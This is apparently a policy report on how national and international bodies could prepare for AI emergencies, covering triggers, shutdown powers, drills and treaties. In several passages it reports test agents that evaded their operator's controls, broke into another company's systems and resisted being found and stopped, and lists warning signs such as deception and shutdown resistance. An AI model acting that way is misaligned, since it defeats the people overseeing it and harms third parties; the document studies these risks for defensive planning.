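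The European Union also has general arrangements for cyber crises. In June 2026 more than 5,000 people took part in a two-day exercise about attacks on railways and shipping, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. It was the first test of a plan that sets out who does what in a cyber crisis. Digital Watch's *EU tests cyber crisis response for rail and maritime networks* reports that the organisers also tested a reserve created to provide support during major incidents.

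Special emergency bodies and powers for AI might also encourage overreaction. Officials whose whole job is to watch for AI emergencies have a reason to find them, and a power to shut down models is tempting to use. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 shows the risk of overreaction, but officials in a general department ordered it under a general export law. If Anthropic's account is right, the government's specialists were less worried than those officials, and giving the specialists more influence might have prevented an overreaction.

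The British attack is also only limited evidence that general bodies are enough. The prime minister was describing his own government's performance three days later, while investigations continued. More importantly, outsiders had apparently used AI as a tool, so the department could protect itself much as it would against other hackers. In a loss of control, somebody would also have to find and stop the AI system. The day before Burnham spoke, Britain's AI Security Institute had warned him that AI abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though it said it was highly uncertain about this.

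General emergency bodies are therefore the natural choice for dealing with the effects of an AI crisis, such as a power cut, but they are much less suited to dealing with its source. Cybersecurity specialists can restore a port's computers, but they need the developer's help to tell how many copies of an agent are still running.

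## What a national authority would need to keep working in an AI crisis

When attackers struck Britain's welfare department in November 2026, the government had a rehearsed plan for cyberattacks, but few governments have a plan for an emergency that starts with an AI system going out of control.

### Which countries have an AI emergency plan

In February 2025, China added "artificial intelligence security" incidents to its National Emergency Response Plan, which also lists earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang and colleagues describe. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for providers of generative AI services. The guidelines divide incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and give steps for preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. But much of the technical detail is still missing, and Chinese AI rules mainly deal with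 harmful content and ordinary security failures. The guidelines, like China's rules for public AI services, may not cover an agent that escapes from an internal test.

In February 2026, The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* called China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Australia's general crisis framework designates a leader for each kind of hazard. The closest match for AI is a cyber incident, an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon affects none of these, so officials who treated it as a cyber incident would call in the wrong people. The article recommended a separate plan that sets out who can order what, and recommended that AI developers and data-centre operators meet emergency officials before a crisis. Australia has since promised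 an AI safety regulator, which could take charge of such a plan.

Preparation elsewhere is uneven. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries using public evidence up to the end of August. About 40% had fairly stable arrangements for responding to AI incidents and recovering from them. Only six had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents, and only seven for warning other countries and holding joint exercises. Chinese institutions led the writing of the report, and public documents cannot show whether an arrangement would work in an emergency outside working hours.

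### Preparing abilities instead of predicting events

Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and damage, then plan for those at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works poorly for AI because experts' forecasts differ so widely. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. The register also treats AI as a chronic problem rather than a possible emergency.

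Capability-based planning, which defence and disaster agencies already use, starts from what a government must be able to do. Planners write a varied set of scenarios and a list of capabilities. Each capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing a model that customers are using. They check each capability against every scenario, asking whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score how much the capability would help and how much harm it would do.

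The choice of scenarios strongly affects which capabilities planners identify. The US government once used 15 scenarios for this purpose, but 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list. Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing three yes-or-no features for each of four types of crisis (loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats involving AI). They then looked for scenarios that covered the different combinations of features, so that they included both deliberate attacks and accidents, for example.

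A full assessment would cover 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios, or 1,820 pairs. The team had time to assess only 13 capabilities, and rated each one at most twice. It judged that a government would have to prepare all but one of them mostly in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 at once, with no realistic substitute for any of them.

Suppose that each of those 12 capabilities works 90% of the time, independently of the others. A government would then complete the whole response, which needs all 12, only about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). If each capability were 95% reliable, the figure would rise to 54%. To reach 90% overall, each would have to work about 99% of the time.

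Real failures are often connected. One power cut, for example, could disable several capabilities. If all 12 worked or failed together, the chance of a complete response would be 90%, but a single fault would disable all of them. The calculation also treats a partial response as useless, although shutting down half of an agent's servers might still limit the damage.

The number 12 is uncertain too. The researchers did the rating themselves and often had to guess, because no state has tried these measures. Another team might have picked other scenarios. The ratings assume a generally competent government, so they can't be used to tell whether Britain or the United States has a given capability. They also don't cover when to use it. Mengesha and colleagues call their numbers illustrative. The pilot is better evidence that the method is workable than that any particular capability should come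 first.

One of its results is still useful for thinking about priorities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules tested. But mobilising institutions could decisively change the outcome in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model in use. So although good coordination helps in almost any crisis, someone also has to be able to switch the system off.

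### Three proposals for the response

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, made an early attempt to identify what the American government lacked. They considered three scenarios: an AI system escapes control after speeding up its own development, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and people bypass a public model's safeguards to get help making biological weapons. RAND's 2025 report, by Somani and colleagues, focuses on loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, covers how to regain control after it has been lost.

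| Proposal | Main subject | What it recommends | Problem it leaves for later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Getting a warning to the right officials | Interviews with developers' staff, a hotline, resident auditors and a preparedness office | What officials would need to shut down a data centre quickly |
| Somani and colleagues, 2025 | Detecting a loss of control and escalating the response | A shared definition, tracking of computing power, protection for whistleblowers and flexible containment measures | Containment methods that work against advanced AI |
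| Gruetzemacher, 2026 | Containing a system and recovering afterwards | Automatic circuit-breakers, authorised escalation and protection of food and power supplies | Detection, verification and international coordination |

The three proposals complement each other fairly well, because each is strongest where another is weak. None has had a real test. The requirements below are in the order an authority would need them.

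### A lead body and a trigger

Wasil and colleagues describe how a warning can get stuck inside a government because a junior official does not know whom to tell, or a senior official does not understand why it matters. Something similar happened in Australia, where the notice about the Medicare portal took five days to reach the government's cyber specialists.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore want governments to name a lead institution for each type of crisis and, if possible, the section within it. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, proposes making the AI centre at NIST the lead for AI risks across the federal government. Naming a lead costs almost nothing, but other agencies might ignore a centre that has no permanent head and no power to give orders.

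A crisis may also not fit any of the agreed types at first, and two lead bodies could each wait for the other to act. One office would need to take charge of every unclear case until somebody had classified it. The National Audit Office, which examines British government spending, found that when the WannaCry ransomware attack struck in May 2017, it was not immediately clear who should lead the health service's response, and hospitals reported the attack to several different bodies, including the police.

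The lead body then needs to know when to start an emergency response. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for doing so after a loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) offers a possible basis for one. It lists seven warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and sets out a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in real use, measurable harm, or three or more signs in a single case. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

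This scale is better suited to tracking a danger over months than to responding to a sudden emergency, because officials could argue for days about whether incidents were "widespread". A trigger for the first hour should be something a person can check quickly, as TEPCO could check whether a reactor had lost power for five minutes. For example, the trigger could be that a developer cannot account for every running copy of a model. It might only require the company to save its logs and call the authority, so a false alarm would cause little disruption. A trigger this simple could still miss a new kind of emergency, and companies might learn to stay just short of it.

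### Company information and people who can read it

CNAS expects developers to share less information voluntarily as they have more to lose from openness. It wants the White House's science office to prepare a plan for compulsory sharing and testing in case the voluntary system proves inadequate. Having a plan ready would save time, though the government would still need a law to put it into force. The authority would need the right to demand logs from cloud companies as well as developers, including logs of internal tests, where the intrusions of 2026 began.

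Wasil and colleagues would also place auditors inside the companies, following the example of nuclear power. The US nuclear regulator usually stations two or more inspectors at each nuclear power station and rotates them after at most seven years so they don't grow too close to the operator. An auditor at OpenAI might have heard about the 27 June alert in casual conversation. But auditors can miss what the company has missed, and even with rotation they may come to share the company's views, which is one way regulatory capture begins.

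An authority needs staff who can interpret the information it receives, and they are probably its largest regular cost. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, or five or six once they take holidays. Keeping two on duty would take about 11. If each cost $250,000 a year including overheads, the total would be about $2.75 million, more than a quarter of the American centre's $10 million budget. Having analysts on call at home would be cheaper, but they would respond more slowly.

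No authority could employ every specialist it might need, so it also needs outside experts who will respond when it calls. Marcus Hutchins, the independent researcher who stopped most of WannaCry's spread, acted on his own initiative. But Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre was already in place to work with him, and it republished his explanation the next day. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments check their standing contacts with laboratories, suppliers and allied regulators before a crisis. They cite Chatham House's finding that officials in 2008, 2017 and 2020 built their response networks after each crisis had begun.

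### Power to restrict or stop a system

Gruetzemacher distinguishes two kinds of loss of control. In an accident, AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, much as automated trading can cause a sudden market crash. In an adversarial case, a system works against the people trying to stop it. The measures become more drastic as incidents become more severe.

| Severity | Adversarial case | Accident |
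|---|---|---|
| Class 0, no more than one data centre | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system | Automatic kill switches and human approval at set points |
| Class 1, several data centres or networks | Cutting off networks and computing power | Emergency shutdown orders and splitting up national networks |
| Class 2, widespread infrastructure | Shutting down power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

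For accidents, he proposes circuit-breakers that act automatically and reset quickly, like the American rule that halts share trading after a steep fall. Adversarial cases call for escalation, with more senior officials authorising each harsher step. Officials keep these measures in force until they have verified that the threat is gone, because a hidden copy could otherwise restart.

Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty. That is plausible for a switch inside a developer's own data centre, but much less so for the national measures in his table, which would need new laws and could disrupt hospitals and banks. He wants a damaged circuit-breaker to disconnect the system by default, but an attacker who knew this could cause a shutdown by damaging one.

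Officials would also find it hard to tell an accident from an adversary in the first hours. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face were mostly trying to find out how their test was scored, yet they evaded controls and worked together against another company's defences. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he has not worked out how responders would tell the two apart. An official who mistook an adversary for an accident might reset the circuit-breaker too early.

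He decides when a class of measures is justified by comparing the damage from the incident with the damage the measures would do. Cutting power could kill people who depend on medical equipment, so class 2 would make sense only against a threat to human survival. He therefore wants governments to protect supplies of food, medicine and electricity beforehand. Officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the country can get through it. The Swiss authorities' reluctance to use their finished plan for Credit Suisse supports this argument.

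An authority also needs to test its power to stop a system before relying on it. In July, OpenAI took nine days to find and stop every version of one research model, even though it was trying to. The authority could ask each developer once a year to shut down all copies of a retired model and record how long it took. This would take some engineers' time and might inconvenience a few customers. The exercise would not prove that a company could stop a model that was hiding, but it could expose problems before a crisis.

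The authority's legal reach also needs attention. The Strategist recommends that Australia bring providers of high-end AI computing clearly under its critical-infrastructure law, so that the government's existing emergency arrangements cover them. This would help with servers in Australia but do little about a model running abroad.

### Communications that survive the response

An authority that orders networks to be disconnected may lose its own email. Japan's nuclear officials lost their emergency centre to radiation and power failures, and in one of RAND's exercises the players realised they could not trust their own messages. During WannaCry, many British hospitals could not email national bodies because the attack had disabled their systems or staff had switched them off as a precaution. People used telephones and WhatsApp on their own devices instead.

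Fukushima and WannaCry show the need for back-up premises more clearly than the AI proposals do. Wasil and colleagues suggest a useful start: putting simple flowcharts and the contact details of developers, computing providers and security officials into the emergency plan. The authority should keep printed copies of these. It would also need a second office on a separate power supply, a way to communicate without the internet, and copies of its files away from its usual cloud provider. Hugging Face's experience suggests that it also needs a capable open-weight model on its own machines. A suitable server costs several hundred thousand dollars, roughly as much as employing one or two analysts.

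Spare equipment fails through neglect, as the missing air filters in Japan's emergency centre showed. Passwords expire and people change phone numbers, so an authority would have to work from its second office regularly to find out what was missing.

### Money and staff during a budget lapse

The US government shut down for 43 days from 1 October 2025 because Congress had not agreed on a budget. Under the Department of Homeland Security's shutdown plan, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, was to keep 889 of its roughly 2,540 employees at work, or about 35%. Those who stayed received no pay until the shutdown ended. NIST, which houses the AI centre, also sent most of its staff home, though there is apparently no public count for the centre itself.

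The government lost a source of information in the same week, when the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on 30 September. The act had protected companies from certain lawsuits when they shared data about attacks. Congress revived it in the law that ended the shutdown, but only until the end of January 2026.

There was no known AI emergency during those 43 days, so the shutdown cannot show how badly the government would have coped with one. American law lets agencies keep or recall staff to protect life and property, but that exception is most useful once officials know that something is wrong. Before then, an analyst who might have spotted the first signs could be barred from working during a shutdown.

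The FDIC and the Federal Reserve, which supervise banks, stayed open because the FDIC collects premiums from banks and the Federal Reserve earns its own income. AI developers could pay similar fees, but an authority that got most of its money from five companies might hesitate to offend one. A reserve fund would be simpler. At $10 million a year, 43 days of the American centre's budget comes to about $1.2 million. Congress would have to let the centre carry the money over from year to year, and could take it back at any time. The European Union has a more general safeguard. If a new budget is late, spending continues each month at up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget.

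The AI centre's leadership has changed repeatedly, so as well as money in reserve, it would need deputies with written authority to make urgent decisions if no director were available.

Finance ministries may question paying people to wait for an emergency. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that if AI accidents become common, the countries that gain most from AI will be those that keep most of its benefits after paying for the damage. A country that handled accidents well could overtake one that had developed the technology first. His scenarios are hypothetical, so they can't show the return on a particular office or fund, but the argument may persuade governments that think safety spending slows growth.

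### Drills that can go badly

Wasil and colleagues want regular emergency drills, and CNAS wants companies and non-profit groups to take part. These drills would mostly take staff time. Britain's health department had a plan for a cyberattack before WannaCry, but the National Audit Office found that the department had not tested it with local health bodies.

A drill is most useful when it can expose the failings of the people who run it. The organisers could start one on a Saturday without notice, disconnect the email, declare the director unreachable and make the developer's first report wrong. They could also measure how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to act, which the table-top exercises mostly did not measure. Officials who expect punishment for a poor result will ask for an easy scenario, as Japan's annual nuclear drills show.

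Scenarios also go out of date. Mengesha and colleagues say that a set of American planning scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping the list of national capabilities long after the threats had changed. They recommend revisiting an AI scenario library whenever agreed warning signs appear. An authority that had rehearsed only for chatbots that help attackers would have been poorly prepared for 1,200 agents exchanging messages.

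### Review while the powers are in use

CNAS recommends regular reports to Congress on AI risks and a review after each incident. Neither would catch a mistaken shutdown while it was still doing harm. The order against Anthropic ended after 18 days without any formal outside check, and many reviews take longer than that to begin.

British surveillance law offers a model for acting quickly. In an urgent case, a warrant can take effect before a judge has seen it, but a judicial commissioner must decide whether to approve it by the end of the third working day after it is issued. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends. Similarly, an AI authority could stop a system on Friday night and defend its evidence to a judge by Wednesday. This would need a few judges with security clearance, and it would take some hours of the analysts' time when they could least spare it.

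Such a deadline could clash with Gruetzemacher's advice to keep containment in place until officials have verified that the threat is gone. Verification might take weeks, and a judge who ended the order on the third day could release a system that was still dangerous. The reviewer would therefore need to be able to narrow an order, for example by restoring a model to hospitals while keeping it away from the open internet. The reviewer would also need technical advisers from outside the authority, because the authority's own analysts would nearly always say their analysis was right.

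## What international bodies would need to keep working in an AI crisis

A national authority can order a shutdown only within its own jurisdiction. If an escaped agent is running on servers abroad, the authority needs another government to act quickly. Governments, researchers and the UN have made five main proposals for organising that help, but none was in operation by early December 2026.

### A duty to notify, with a shared severity scale

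States already have to warn each other about dangerous outbreaks and about nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. A similar duty for AI would require a government to tell others about a serious incident and rate it on a common scale, using facts that someone can check on the first day. For example, level 1 might mean that an AI agent had broken its operator's controls, level 2 that it had entered someone else's systems, and level 3 that nobody could account for all its copies.

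The idea has broad support in general terms. Amodei asked the Security Council for an international reporting system in September. On 9 November, nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call, a declaration organised by French President Emmanuel Macron. In the full text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories recognise the value of classifying incidents the same way and sharing timely information about serious ones. But they set no levels or deadlines, and they say only that it would be worth exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help.

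In July 2026, a reporting duty that fell only on the developer's country would have achieved little, because the US government could not report what OpenAI had not yet discovered. The attack might not have counted as a cross-border event, since Hugging Face also has its headquarters in the United States. A duty on the victim's country would have been more useful. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July that an unidentified agent had broken in. American officials could have sent other governments a description of the attack, and each government could have asked its developers whether they recognised it. That might have identified OpenAI up to four days sooner, although the agents had already gone.

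A government may hesitate to report an AI incident that embarrasses one of its own companies, and a treaty may not penalize it for staying silent, just as the nuclear convention does not. But silence is risky when someone else can reveal the incident, as Sweden did when its instruments detected radiation from Chernobyl. A company whose servers were attacked by an AI agent can often reveal the attack. Requiring victims' countries to report such attacks would make exposure more likely.

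In the March 2026 paper on the coordination gap, Mengesha draws on the health and nuclear rules but proposes a different system, a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a set of crisis scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans that set out what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had committed. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps, such as two companies each expecting the other to cut off a server. A company that failed to act when its own plan called for it could forfeit a bond, and good plans could help a company qualify for government contracts.

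If OpenAI had filed a plan to stop any test whose agents took over an internal service, it might have stopped the test when it discovered such a takeover in early July, days before the agents reached Hugging Face. No warning between governments could have done as much. But OpenAI would have had to choose that trigger itself, and Mengesha expects companies to resist precise triggers because they limit managers' freedom. Mengesha responds that critics should compare such arrangements with today's lack of coordination rather than demand a guarantee.

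### Treaties drafted in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties now and adopt them when a crisis makes agreement possible. States would settle the main obligations, the wording and the general approach to compliance in advance. They would write each treaty in modules so they could adopt the parts that suited the crisis. Where possible, they would use existing bodies to enforce it.

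Their precedent is the October 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer. The treaty's members agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, climate-warming gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States led work on a full draft, which was ready years before enough governments supported it. Negotiators also held informal talks in which countries could try out ideas without committing themselves.

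The Kigali Amendment is better evidence that patient negotiation can work than that governments can act quickly. Governments began proposing versions of it in 2009, and it took effect only in January 2019. No emergency prompted the agreement. The negotiators also had a treaty to amend, a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, and substitutes for many uses of the gases it covers. AI has no comparable treaty or fund. The nuclear notification convention is a closer precedent, because it followed a disaster and drew on existing guidelines.

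A draft treaty on notification could have made a difference in September, when national leaders gathered in New York with the July attack fresh in their minds. They could have negotiated over it or signed it. It would not have helped anyone during the attack itself.

Drafting in advance can also leave the hardest arguments for later. Wilkinson and colleagues would let governments postpone questions of enforcement, cost and limits on sovereignty. WHO's members did something similar with the Pandemic Agreement, which still lacks its annex. The best response is to keep the first treaty narrow. A duty to notify places little burden on governments, so they could adopt it while they kept arguing about inspections.

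### A crisis role for the AI institutes

Wilkinson and colleagues also propose giving the network of AI institutes a formal role in emergencies. It would host rapid-response teams from allied countries, much as WHO brings together medical experts during outbreaks. The teams would help diagnose the problem, limit the damage and coordinate governments' responses. The researchers suggest building on groups that already trust each other, such as the G7 or the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing arrangement between five English-speaking countries.

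Governments have not given the International Network of AI Safety Institutes a role in emergencies. When leaders agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to create the network, the UK government said the network's work would include monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents". Its mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, describes a forum for technical expertise. The Paris Call's signatories see a role for it in making evaluations easier to compare, but do not give it one in emergencies.

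In July a team could have helped Hugging Face read its log after the commercial models refused, and asked its contacts at each large developer whether the company was running cyberattack tests that week. Someone at OpenAI might then have made the connection before 20 July.

Developers give the institutes early access to models partly because they trust the institutes' staff. If the same staff collected evidence in an emergency, developers might share less in normal times. The teams could reduce this risk by working for the victim, who has useful logs and wants help, and leaving the police and regulators to investigate the developer. Staffing would be a harder problem, because the American centre is small and would have few analysts to lend.

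### The UN emergency platform

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an emergency platform in 2021 and detailed it in a March 2023 policy brief. It would have been a set of procedures rather than a permanent body. In a large enough shock, the Secretary-General would have brought together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others for a limited time. His examples of such shocks included large-scale disruption in cyberspace. He asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene the platform, so that he would not have to negotiate for it during a crisis.

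Member states gave the UN Secretary-General much less than he had proposed when they adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024. The Pact left out the emergency platform and the standing authority to convene it. Member states affirmed his role in bringing governments together in a crisis and asked him to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response, within existing authorities and in consultation with them.

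The Hugging Face attack would not have activated the platform in any case. The Pact defines a complex global shock as one with severe consequences for a significant proportion of countries, and this attack mainly affected two companies. The platform would be more useful if AI-driven attacks disabled hospitals and ports in 40 countries, because someone would have to coordinate medicine and food supplies.

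Some governments feared that the Secretary-General would decide by himself what counted as a crisis and intrude on the Security Council's work. Supporters could reply that he could only have convened people, and no state would have had to obey him. Those limits would have protected states' sovereignty, but they also mean the platform could not have made a developer hand over its logs. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to ask for the platform again.

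### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories are the president of the European Commission and leaders from 20 states, including Finland, Norway, Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. News reports often wrongly credit it to 22 states.

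The leaders ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

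Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also prefers that model, within the UN, but is open to other forms so that governments hostile to the UN do not reject the institution. Støre considers the G7 and G20 more focused than the UN, according to a Politico interview relayed in DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

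The call was still only a statement in early December. It creates no agency and does not define the thresholds, as Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Guterres welcomed it, and the Paris Call cites it. France and Britain, which had not signed in September, signed the Paris Call. But governments had apparently not opened negotiations on an agency.

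An agency with inspectors might have learned of the takeover inside OpenAI in early July, if it had already existed and the United States had let it in. The mandatory testing demanded in the call would have helped less, because the July attack began in a test. More testing without better isolation could cause more escapes. In a separate open letter, 400 scientists from 34 countries call for developers to cut potentially dangerous models off from outside networks during tests, under independent supervision, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). Physical isolation might have prevented the attack without any new agency.

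Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the US could act now by enforcing European law and laws against computer intrusion. His concern about timing has a precedent, since the IAEA opened more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953. But governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate a new agreement. Enforcement also does little for a country like Kenya, which has no major developer to prosecute.

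### What would still work under strain

All five proposals assume some cooperation that might be missing in a real emergency.

| Proposal | If the US or China stayed out | If the host state withheld information | If normal communications were down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | Other states could still report attacks on their own networks | Victims' reports would still circulate | It would need a backup line and named contacts |
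| Treaty drafted in advance | Others could adopt it, but it would not bind the absent state | States might suspect a breach but struggle to prove it | Officials could follow steps they had already agreed |
| Crisis role for AI institutes | China is already outside; without the US, teams would lose their best route to most leading developers | Teams could examine victims' machines and open-weight models | Teams could travel with their own equipment |
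| UN emergency platform | The Secretary-General could convene the others | He would depend on victims and the press | UN relief agencies could use their satellite links |
| International agency | It could set standards but inspect few leading laboratories | It would need inspection rights that the host had already accepted | Inspectors already on site could keep working |

Evidence from victims would remain available in most of these failures, which is a good reason to build the first arrangements around it. Victims can describe what an agent did to them, but finding its other copies would still require the developer's records.

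Mengesha's registry helps when people cannot talk to each other. If a cloud company has filed a plan to isolate certain servers after losing contact with a developer, others can prepare for the isolation without calling the company. They need a copy of the plan on paper or on a machine that still works.

### Everyone, or a few allies

A body open to every country can warn all those at risk, but its members may disagree even about its basic role. In late November, a UN committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian-proposed draft resolution on AI governance, over American and EU objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft supports the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. The EU objected even though eight of its member governments had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call two months earlier, which suggests that governments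 that want the UN to do more about AI may want different things.

A small group of countries can agree faster, but many of the countries in danger will be outside it. Mills (2026) reported in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* that a UN advisory body found 118 of the 193 member states had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives. Most of the 118 were poorer countries, which an AI agent spreading across the internet could still reach.

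Small groups can also become rival blocs. China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 signatories (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions on the Paris Call, but the United States did not sign it, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). If each bloc shared alerts only among its members, neither could easily rule out the other as the source of an attack like the one in July.

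A small group of countries set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) in less than a year. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger proposed joint action by oil-importing countries in December 1973. Ministers met in Washington in February 1974, and 16 countries signed the founding agreement that November. They saved time by placing the agency inside the OECD, which already had staff and an oil committee, and by applying the agreement provisionally until it took effect in 1976.

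An AI body could copy some features of the agreement. Members had to keep oil reserves, and to share oil if they lost 7% of their normal supply. When the agency's staff found that a shortage had reached that level, sharing would start unless a large majority of members voted to stop it. Governments also had to obtain data from the oil companies, which understood the market better than any ministry.

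But the agency came too late for the embargo that prompted it. When the Iranian revolution cut supplies in 1979, the shortage across the whole group was too small to trigger the sharing plan, and members did not start it even though oil prices more than doubled. They first released reserves together in January 1991. France stayed out until 1992, and the founders did not include poor importing countries, which high prices had hurt badly. The case supports the claim that governments can create an institution in about a year if they have a shared interest and an existing organisation to put it in, but it does not show that they can do so during an emergency or that the institution will work in the next one.

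The IEA's founders also owned the oil reserves they would need most. A group of AI allies without the United States would have good analysts but few of the leading developers' logs. It could protect its members' networks and help victims, but would rely on the US government or the companies for the rest.

It would be sensible for a small group to send investigators and for alerts to go to every country. Some governments will object that an alert could teach a hostile state how to attack. The sender could reduce that danger by describing the signs of an intrusion and the defensive steps, while sharing the method of attack only within the small group.

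### What needs a treaty and what does not

Officials could arrange much of what these bodies need by ordinary agreement. Each government could name an AI contact who answers calls at night, exchange numbers with the others and make a test call every month. The institutes could write a one-page incident form and try out a severity scale on the cases of 2026. They could also settle security clearances, confidentiality terms and travel costs for lending investigators in advance, since these are slow to negotiate once an attack has begun. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the UN's technology office could write its own procedures for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty. Britain could then put these arrangements on the G20's agenda during its 2027 presidency, in which Prime Minister Burnham plans to give AI a prominent place, according to Libnanews' *International security of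 the AI* (2026).

The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already meets part of this need. It requires members to keep a contact point available at all hours and lets one member ask another to preserve computer data quickly. The United States, Japan, Australia and most European countries belong to it. If an AI agent broke into a computer in one of these countries, investigators could ask another member to stop a cloud company from deleting its logs. But China and Russia are not members, and the convention is about investigating crimes, so it would not let one country order another to shut down a server.

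National laws would next have to give governments the right to collect logs, which they need before they can pass any on. The laws would also have to let governments share a company's confidential data with foreign investigators.

States need a treaty if they want binding commitments from each other that will hold during a dispute. These include a duty to notify, inspections that the host cannot refuse when the time comes, and a promise to act within hours when another country asks for a server to be isolated. The United States and China are unlikely to accept all three soon. Wilkinson and colleagues say China cannot accept outside access to confidential model parameters, and Washington has rejected global oversight. Notification would be the easiest of the three for them to accept, and their planned incident channel is a step towards it.
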